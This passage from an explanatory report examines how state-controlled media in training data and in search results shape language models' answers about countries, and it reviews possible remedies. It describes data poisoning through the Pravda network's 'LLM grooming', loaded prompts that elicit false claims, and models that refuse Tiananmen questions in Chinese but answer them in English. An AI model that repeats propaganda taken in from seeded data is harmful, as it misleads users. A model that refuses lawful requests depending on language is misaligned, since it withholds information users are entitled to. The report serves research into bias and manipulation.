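Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the rise comes from labelling, because Li and colleagues applied 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings reclassified the agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

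The sharpest rise began in late 2024, when independent publishers blocked web crawlers. The number of their pages fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. The mix can therefore become more one-sided even if no government publishes more. These figures exclude private newspapers, so they don't show how one-sided English news is as a whole.

### Finding scripted news in the data

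Counting pages by source misses text that other sites have copied. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *State media control influences large language models* by searching for the wording itself. Their six studies trace Chinese state text from open training data to the answers of commercial models, then look for the same pattern in other countries.

They started with two sets of articles that they call state-coordinated. One contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political ideas. They compared both sets with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl.

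The comparison measured how many five-word sequences two documents shared, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions). A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

By this measure, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. The rate ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, but was close to the overall rate for documents about football or the weather. By the same method, only 0.13% of the collection matched Chinese Wikipedia, although the two sets of source documents were of similar size.

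Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the wording had reached the collection through other websites, which helps explain why the match rate is much higher than the 0.2% that Li and colleagues found by looking at state media addresses. The two studies also used different collections and definitions.

A document can match without repeating the government's view throughout. Most matching documents shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article, and many were web pages that combined several unrelated pieces of text. A page could also match because it quoted an official statement to criticise it.

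### Have commercial models learned the phrases?

Waight and colleagues couldn't search the training data of commercial models, so they tested what the models had memorised. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words of each, and checked whether it produced the rest. A completion counted as memorised if less than 40% of it would have to change to match the original.

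The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. That was at least as high as their rate for phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training text, so even rates this low are good evidence that the models were trained on text containing the phrases.

The rates don't show how much of the training data was state-coordinated, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that recur often. Memorising a slogan also doesn't show that a model agrees with it. A model could have learned the slogan from a foreign newspaper that quoted it.

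### Equal amounts of text, different answers

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues ran a pretraining experiment with Llama 2 13B, a small open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained copies of it on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled news media, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length
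- general web documents of similar length, excluding anything that matched state-coordinated text

Each copy received up to 64,000 documents, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They then gave all versions the same post-training in English so that they could answer questions, and asked them 144 about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model that had the post-training but no extra Chinese text, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the answer from the model trained on it about 50% of the time.

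All three kinds of text made answers in Chinese more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 of them, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes, as did the one trained on 64,000 general web documents. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described China's system as a hybrid. The one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

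This design separates the volume of text from its slant. If Llama 2's only problem were too little Chinese training text, equal numbers of documents of similar length should have changed its answers by about the same amount. They didn't, so the content of the documents must matter as well.

The best-controlled comparison is between scripted and unscripted news, because the articles cover similar topics from the same years. The difference between their effects is a reasonable estimate of what scripting adds, but it probably understates the effect of media control as a whole, since the unscripted articles also came from state-controlled media.

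The comparison with general web text is harder to interpret, because those documents matched the scripted articles only in length, and probably most of them had nothing to do with politics. Some of the difference could therefore come from the amount of text about Chinese politics rather than its slant. A fairer comparison would use independent Chinese-language reporting on the same events.

The rise after training on general web text is also hard to interpret. Ordinary Chinese writers may portray their country more favourably than English-language writers do. But the training also improved Llama 2's Chinese, and GPT-4o might have rated its answers as more favourable just because they were more fluent.

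The win rate measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so 80% could reflect many small changes. Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. The results were similar when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much each document matters in a commercial model. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text to balance the new articles, and the researchers added them at the end of pretraining, when documents tend to have more influence. All three kinds of text had a smaller effect when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so a developer's choices after pretraining can partly hide a slant the model learned earlier.

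Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese changed answers most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, somewhat less in Korean, and least in other languages, including English. Chinese, Japanese and, to a smaller extent, Korean share some tokens, the chunks of text that models process. This suggests one reason why the same model can give different answers about a country in different languages.

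### The same pattern in commercial models

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair could be compared in a single language. Nine human raters then compared the pairs without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is consistent with guessing.

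However, the 52.8% is an average across some questions where most raters preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt and others where most preferred the answer to the English one. A larger test, with models as judges, helps explain this. It found no clear difference for the United States or Britain, but answers about Russia and North Korea were often more favourable in Chinese too. Friendly coverage of both countries in Chinese media might explain that, but Chinese writers' pride in their own country wouldn't.

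In the same test, the larger models showed a stronger effect on questions about China. The Chinese-prompted answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. If larger models differed only in having fewer gaps in their knowledge, we might have expected their answers in the two languages to be more alike.

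The researchers also worried that their own questions might be unusual, so they repeated the test with questions about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, every model they tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

These tests can't show that state media caused the difference. Chinese text written without official influence might still be more favourable to China than English text is, and a model might also adjust its answer to the kind of person likely to ask in Chinese. Training text from the Chinese web doesn't explain everything either. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. DeepSeek may have used a different mix of text, different post-training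 or both.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If media control is responsible, the same thing should happen in other countries where the government controls the press. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Denmark. The 70% threshold excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic, whose text comes from many countries with different media systems.

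Researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about 134 questions on each country, in the country's own language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly less favourable.

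Weak language skills are probably not the main cause of the pattern. Models are trained on little Turkmen text, for example, and might give bland, positive answers because they write it poorly. But when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the pattern disappeared. Poor command of a language should have affected those answers too.

The result is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in other ways, and people there may avoid criticising the government online even when no official has scripted what they write. Such self-censorship would also result from political control, but it is a different explanation from training on state media.

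Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive and that each has other possible explanations. Their measure of state-coordinated text captures only part of the government's influence. They also lack the ideal comparison, a commercial model trained without such text. They argue that media control explains all six results together better than the alternatives do.

The main tests used models that are old by late 2026. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country comparison on the newest models available when the article appeared, and readers can explore the results on their project website. Chupilkin's finding that three recent models differed across languages on the war in Ukraine also suggests that the problem persists.

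### One-sided text can change both facts and judgments

Training data can skew a model's judgment as well as leave gaps in its knowledge, so bias doesn't come only from what a developer adds later. For example, slanted articles can leave out bad news, which creates a selective gap, and also teach a model to judge the remaining facts more kindly, which creates evaluative skew.

Coverage of Crimea shows how training data could give a model both unequal knowledge and unequal judgment. Li and colleagues found about 216,000 English-language articles from Russian state-controlled media and 4,000 from Ukrainian state-controlled media. On most topics related to Crimea, at least 95% of the facts they extracted came from the Russian articles. A model that learned only from these articles would therefore learn mostly the facts that Russian media choose to report. The articles also describe the 2014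 takeover in different terms. In one Russian article, Crimea "rejoined Russia", while in a Ukrainian one, Russia "annexed" it. A model would learn much the same basic fact from either article, but with a different judgment attached.

The illustrative equation can separate these effects. The table below keeps the general expectation at 5.5 and reuses the example of a country that deserves a 3 but looks like a 4.5 in text that omits bad news. In the last row, the text also excuses the government's conduct, which creates a skew of 1 point.

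| What the model learned from | Rating from memory | Rating with full facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| A little balanced text (w = 0.4) | 4.5 | 3 |
| A lot of balanced text (w = 0.9) | 3.25 | 3 |
| A lot of text that omits bad news (w = 0.9) | 4.6 | 3 |
| A lot of text that omits bad news and excuses the rest (w = 0.9, s = 1) | 5.6 | 4 |

When rating a country from memory, a model trained on a small amount of balanced text and a model trained on a lot of flattering text give almost the same rating. Training on more text of the same kind would correct the first model but not the second. Supplying the facts corrects both, but it leaves a 1-point error in the model that has also learned to excuse the government.

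The pretraining experiment gives some reason to think that slanted text teaches judgments. Llama 2 already described China as an autocracy before it saw any scripted news, so the new articles could add flattering facts but couldn't keep it from learning what it already knew. Its later answer also relied on a different idea of democracy, in which China's socialist system counts as democratic because it reflects the will of the people. That looks more like a change of standard than a missing fact. Still, the model may have forgotten some of what it knew, or the flattering facts may have outweighed the rest.

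Li and colleagues also changed the text available to models, without changing the models themselves, by letting four of them search state media while answering the BorderLines questions about disputed territories. In one setup, models asked a question in a claimant's language retrieved only that country's English-language state media. Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R then agreed with Wikipedia about who controls a territory more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the other claimants' languages. The one-sided documents clearly changed the answers, but they could have done so by supplying selected facts, a verdict, or both.

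A more direct test would be to ask the models from the pretraining experiment the same questions about China and, say, Peru, changing only the country's name. If the model trained on scripted news excused China more than Peru for the same conduct, and the model trained on general web text treated them alike, the scripted articles would have taught the first model a more lenient standard for China. If both models treated the countries alike, the favourable answers in the original experiment would more likely have come from the facts the models had learned.

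## Which remedy fits which cause

A developer who finds that a model rates two countries unevenly can give it facts, change how it judges, or change when it answers. Each remedy acts mainly on one cause.

| Cause | Remedies | What they leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Supplied documents, retrieval, more regional training text, stating uncertainty | A kinder or harsher standard for one country |
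| Evaluative skew | Hiding irrelevant country names, fixed criteria, further post-training | Facts the model never learned |
| Response policy | New refusal rules, accepting hypothetical premises | The facts and standards behind the answer |

The wrong remedy can make ratings worse. In the illustrative equation, a model with no skew knew country A well and country B poorly, and rated them 3.25 and 4.5 although both deserved a 3. Suppose a developer mistakes this for favouritism and trains the model to rate countries like B 1.25 points lower. B now gets 3.25, the same as A. But a country that deserves an 8, and that the model knows as poorly as B, falls from 6.5 to 5.25.

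The opposite mistake mostly wastes effort, because more facts barely change the rating of a country that the model already knows well but favours.

### Supplying documents and letting models search

The most direct way to fill a knowledge gap is to give the model a document that contains the missing facts. This works well when someone has already found the right document, but much less well when the model has to find it.

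*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested both situations with 600 claims, 100 from each of six regions. Half were true statements from leading news outlets, and half were false claims that the news agency AFP had debunked. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B labelled each claim "true", "false" or "unclear". They worked first from memory, then with tools for looking up Wikipedia pages, and then with the news report or AFP fact check that contained the claim. The table shows the three models' average accuracy, counting "unclear" as wrong.

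| Region | From memory (%) | With Wikipedia (%) | With the right document (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 89.3 | 73.0 | 100.0 |
| Europe | 85.0 | 63.0 | 98.7 |
| Asia-Pacific | 81.3 | 57.7 | 99.7 |
| Latin America | 75.0 | 49.0 | 97.3 |
| Middle East | 74.7 | 46.7 | 98.7 |
| Africa | 58.7 | 33.7 | 98.3 |

With the right document, every model scored at least 97% in every region, and the gap between the table's top three and bottom three regions shrank to 2 points or less. This suggests that unequal knowledge caused most of the original gap. But the test was easy because fact checks include an explicit verdict, which might also override a skewed judgment.

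Adding Wikipedia did not close the gap. The gap was about 19 points for GPT-4o with or without it. Llama's gap rose from 14 to 16 points, which could be chance, and Claude's rose from 14 to 29.

Coelho and colleagues conclude that access to a general source like Wikipedia is not a viable way to remove regional differences. But their results suggest that much of the drop in accuracy with Wikipedia came from models answering "unclear" more often. GPT-4o called 184 claims unclear from memory and 396 with Wikipedia, while Claude went from 49 to 285. When they did give a verdict, they were about as accurate as before. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time from memory and 97% with Wikipedia, and Claude was right 92% of the time in both cases. Wikipedia often has nothing on a particular news claim, so the models may have searched, found no confirmation and declined to give a verdict. Llama seldom answered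 "unclear" and lost only 2 points of accuracy overall.

Better sources would probably help more. Retrieval nearly closed the income gap in the earlier test of World Bank statistics, which are much easier to look up than news claims. Web search also reduced the difference between ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies, but supplying selected news reduced it further. The three models in the fact-checking study date from 2024, and newer ones may search more effectively.

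Answering "unclear" can be a reasonable remedy, although it only warns users about the knowledge gap. Answering from memory, Llama gave a verdict on all but seven claims, and 83% of its verdicts were right, compared with 94% of GPT-4o's. A journalist checking a claim about Kenya might well prefer GPT-4o's caution. But if a model is unsure mostly about poorer regions, people there get fewer answers.

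When a user asks for a rating, the model could give a range and explain it, such as "between 3 and 6, because I have little information about this country's courts." This is more honest than a bare 4.5, which looks as well founded as a rating of Germany.

### When the supplied text is wrong

Retrieval also relies on the model to reject bad documents, and models aren't very good at this. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for advice in 9,261 everyday situations across 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia, where people don't usually open gifts straight away, hands the host a wrapped present. Some prompts stated the local custom correctly, and others stated the opposite.

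When the prompt named only the country, the models' advice matched the documented custom 58 to 75% of the time. Adding the true custom raised this to between 93 and 96%, and adding the false one lowered it to between 16 and 43%.

The models still had the correct information. When Arif and colleagues blocked the false statement inside the model while it answered, the share of correct advice rose from 18% to 58% for Llama and from 14% to 67% for Gemma. Both scores were almost the same as when the prompt stated no custom. An evaluator who saw only the wrong answers might have recorded a knowledge gap and supplied more documents, even though a document had caused the errors.

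Models resisted false statements somewhat better for countries they knew better, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.56 across countries. Retrieval errors may therefore do the most harm for the countries models know least, which are also the ones where they most need retrieval.

Fine-tuning on examples that contained false customs helped a great deal. The models then gave correct advice 85 to 93% of the time despite the false statement, and the improvement extended to countries not in the training examples. They did slightly worse when the stated custom was true.

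### Kremlin-linked sites and missing coverage

Some documents are deliberately false. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. Some researchers therefore suspect that the network is aimed more at chatbots, through search results and training data, than at people, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

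The best-known evidence comes from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, using a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation for each claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers.

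The following month, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, with four runs per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

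They attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which credible sources have published little. If the network had corrupted chatbots in general, they argue, its sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. But none of the 96 answers to broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, cited the network. All 34 citations came from the narrower questions, which included whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

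This is good evidence that missing coverage matters, but weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, because a propagandist can most easily influence a chatbot on a subject nobody else has written about. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, so it doesn't seem to target data voids. But bulk copying could also be deliberate, and it would have the most effect where credible coverage is thin.

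The results also depend on the product. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited the network, and Grok gave the other six. Gemini never cited it but gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, so most of those answers must have come from somewhere else, such as other websites or the model's own guesses.

### Why the audits disagree

A third audit, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), helps explain the difference. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five topics related to the war in Ukraine, in five languages. Each topic had a neutral question, a biased question and a "malicious" request for material to support a fixed opinion.

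| | Alyukov and colleagues | NewsGuard | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 416 | 450 | 300 |
| Share of loaded questions | None | Two thirds | Two thirds |
| Answers that repeat a false claim | 5% | 34% | Not measured |
| Answers that link to the Pravda network | 8% | 12% | Under 1% |
| Answers that cite any Russian state-attributed source | No overall figure | No overall figure | 18% |

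The ISD's 18% measures citations of a much wider set of sources, including the broadcaster RT and official government channels. A chatbot can cite these sources while disagreeing with them, so the figure is not a rate of false answers.

The chatbots in the ISD audit cited Russian state-attributed sources more often when the wording was more slanted, in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. But the subject often changed along with the wording. On military recruitment, the neutral question asked whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers, while the malicious one asked for examples of men being grabbed off the street. Russian outlets probably write about the second topic more than other outlets do, so even an impartial search would return more of their articles.

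Loaded questions could account for most of the gap between 5% and 34%. If NewsGuard's innocent questions had produced false answers 5% of the time, its other two kinds would need to average only about 48% to produce the published 34%. NewsGuard asked, for example, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes something that never happened, and six of ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" According to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), that version produced no citations of the network.

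But wording can't explain everything. NewsGuard also asked a neutral question about whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and four of the ten chatbots repeated that false story as fact. The audits also tested different chatbots and scored them differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

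The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), a NewsGuard editor, also blames gaps in credible coverage. One example is the story that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military denied it, but almost nothing else online connected that name with the war, and several chatbots repeated the story.

Blocking the Pravda network's sites is only a partial remedy. Sadeghi of NewsGuard reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing those sites but still repeated the same claims from other Russian sources. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI developers a service for countering such claims. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for reliable journalism and warnings on searches that hit a data void. Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbots block Russian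 state-attributed sources or at least label them.

The problem persists. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in July that researchers had found chatbots, including Gemini, citing a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. Those claims covered the news in general, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 34% for the Pravda network.

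When models rate countries, the main danger is that retrieval selectively misses information. If most of the available pages about a government come from that government, a model that searches will find plenty of documents but still miss the bad news.

### Training on more regional text

Training on more text from a region could fill a knowledge gap more permanently than retrieval, which has to succeed every time a user asks a question. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it.

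Kunz (2025), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*, measured how further training on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text affected a model's knowledge of Sweden. With student assistants, she wrote 1,293 questions about Swedish public figures and sports events, then compared Meta's Llama 3 8B with a version that the organisation AI Sweden had trained further on such text. When asked in Swedish, the original model answered 257 questions correctly and the retrained one 299.

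That net gain of 42 came from the retrained model getting 134 questions right that the original had missed, but missing 92 that the original had got right. It mostly gained facts about people who are little known abroad, such as television presenters. The losses were odder. For example, it no longer correctly answered where the Gothenburg half marathon starts, although Swedish text surely mentions that race more often than English text does.

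The language of the added text seems to matter as well as the amount. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) continued training a small English model on Portuguese web pages and found that this improved its performance more than further training in English. They filtered the pages with rules about text structure and classifiers for educational, scientific and toxic content.

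Neither study shows what happens to judgment. Training that adds to a model's knowledge of Sweden might also make its judgments of Sweden more favorable, since Swedes wrote much of the new text. To find out, an evaluator could run both the knowledge test and a country-name swap, for example between Sweden and Portugal, before and after the extra training.

Adding regional text can make a model more favourable to a government that controls the press, as scripted Chinese news did to Llama 2. A filter for quality or toxicity probably wouldn't remove such articles, because they are usually well written and polite. Developers adding regional text should therefore check who published it, and include independent reporting from exiled or foreign media where domestic reporting is restricted.

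### Hiding names and fixing criteria

The simplest remedy for unequal judgment is to remove the country's name. This makes sense when the prompt already contains everything relevant, such as when a teacher asks a model to grade essays by students from several countries.

Other details can still reveal the country. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Replacing explicit nationalities with personal names typical of those nationalities reduced stereotyped errors but did not eliminate them.

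Removing a country's name does not necessarily make a model neutral. When Arif and colleagues named no country, the models' advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than customs elsewhere. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. Hiding names therefore suits tasks where every country should get the same answer, but can do harm where the right answer depends on local conditions.

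An application can often leave out the user's nationality as well. Abboud and colleagues added it to some of their war crime scenarios and found that the models' answers changed considerably, though rarely in a consistent direction. The exceptions were two Qwen models, which judged the aggressor more leniently when the user came from the aggressor's country.

Fixed criteria are more useful when the model has to know which country it is assessing. A user can ask whether a court approved a newspaper's closure, how long it lasted and whether the paper could appeal, rather than whether the government was right to close it, and then apply the same scoring rule to every country. The evidence for this is indirect. In the tests of everyday advice, stating the expected behaviour helped more than stating a general value such as avoiding offence. A rule such as "Score 2 if no court approved the closure"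 should likewise constrain a model more than the instruction "be fair to all countries".

Criteria also make the cause of a difference easier to find. If the model gets the court's role wrong, it lacks a fact. If its answers on the criteria are the same for Peru and Portugal but it calls only Peru's closure excessive, it is judging the two countries by different standards.

Salnikov and colleagues found that simple debiasing prompts had a limited effect on models' preference for particular national accounts of history. A general instruction to be unbiased contains no new information about either country, so it can't correct an error that comes from missing facts.

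Telling a model to be unbiased can also make it deny real differences. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tested models on questions where the correct answer differs between social groups. With this instruction, the models did worse, even on purely factual questions, because they reversed answers that had been correct. The equivalent for countries would be a model that correctly states that one government has jailed 50 reporters and another none, but rates their press as equally free.

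### Further post-training

Prompts have to be repeated in every conversation, so a developer would rather correct the model itself. Bladon and Bent's results suggest that post-training is the right place to do this, at least for verdicts on disputes between countries. In six of their seven model families, the spread of preferences across countries ranged from 2.4 to 8.9 percentage points in the base model and from 7.7 to 33.6 points after post-training.

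In the seventh family, the Chinese GLM 4, the spread instead fell from 19.9 points to 3.8, which suggests that post-training can also make a model more even-handed. But Bladon and Bent couldn't verify that GLM's base model had received only pretraining. They also didn't test factual knowledge, so it's unclear whether the change made the model less accurate.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried to correct a related problem, models' inaccurate portrayals of people's values in different countries. They told three models to answer World Values Survey questions as people of a given country, sex, age and education level, and compared the answers with those of real respondents.

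Their measure was the normalised Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many answers would have to change, and by how many steps, to make the two sets match. On a scale with N options:

normalised distance = average number of steps / (N − 1)

If all the real respondents chose "agree" on a four-point scale and the model always chose "strongly agree", every answer would be one step off and the distance would be 1/3.

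They then trained the models further, each on the five groups it represented worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples. For the Polish model Bielik, the distance fell by 16.8% and all five groups improved. This made the model more accurate, but not clearly more even-handed. The five worst groups were all older Americans before the training and all older Chinese people afterwards.

Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training moved the bias instead of removing it. That may be right, but a change in which groups rank worst doesn't prove it. If the model's accuracy improved for the older Americans and stayed the same for the older Chinese groups, the Chinese groups would move to the bottom even though the model had become no less accurate about them. In either case, a developer who checked only the five target groups would have missed that the model was now least accurate about people in a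 different country.

The study is also about how well a model represents people's opinions, which is different from how it judges their governments. A fuller test of a correction for national bias would report closed-book accuracy and country-name swap results before and after the training, for countries that were and weren't in the training examples.

### Changing when the model answers

A model that has the answer but withholds it needs a different refusal rule rather than more facts. GLM-Z1, for example, answered questions about Tiananmen accurately in English but refused them in Chinese. The developer can train the model to respond to the content of a request regardless of country or language, so that someone asking for help with a lawful petition gets the same response whether the city is Canadian or Chinese.

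Users and evaluators can do less. Bladon and Bent tried to reduce refusals by telling the post-trained models that both sides had valid perspectives, "but if you had to choose one answer". In English, Llama 3 still assigned only 55% of its probability to the two permitted answers, and Mistral only 9%. Mistral's base model assigned even less, so the answer format may have been part of the problem. Even so, the results show that a prompt instruction doesn't guarantee a usable answer.

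Looser refusal rules also have drawbacks. In the ISD audit, Gemini was the only chatbot that declined some of the loaded questions about Ukraine, and it cited the fewest Russian state-attributed sources. After a rule change, a model that used to decline all comparisons of two governments may also turn out to favour one of them, so the evaluator needs to repeat the country-name swap.

If a model disputes hypothetical scenarios, the prompt can include an instruction to accept the premise. This helped some of the models in the war crime scenarios.

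This remedy conflicts with the training that taught models to resist false customs. A model that questions every premise will question a false document about Indonesia, but it will also object when a scenario gives Yemen an air force. A developer could train the model to accept what a prompt marks as hypothetical and to check what the prompt presents as fact. It would then be useful to test the model on both the war crime scenarios and the false customs, because a model that believed everything could pass the first test but would fail the second.
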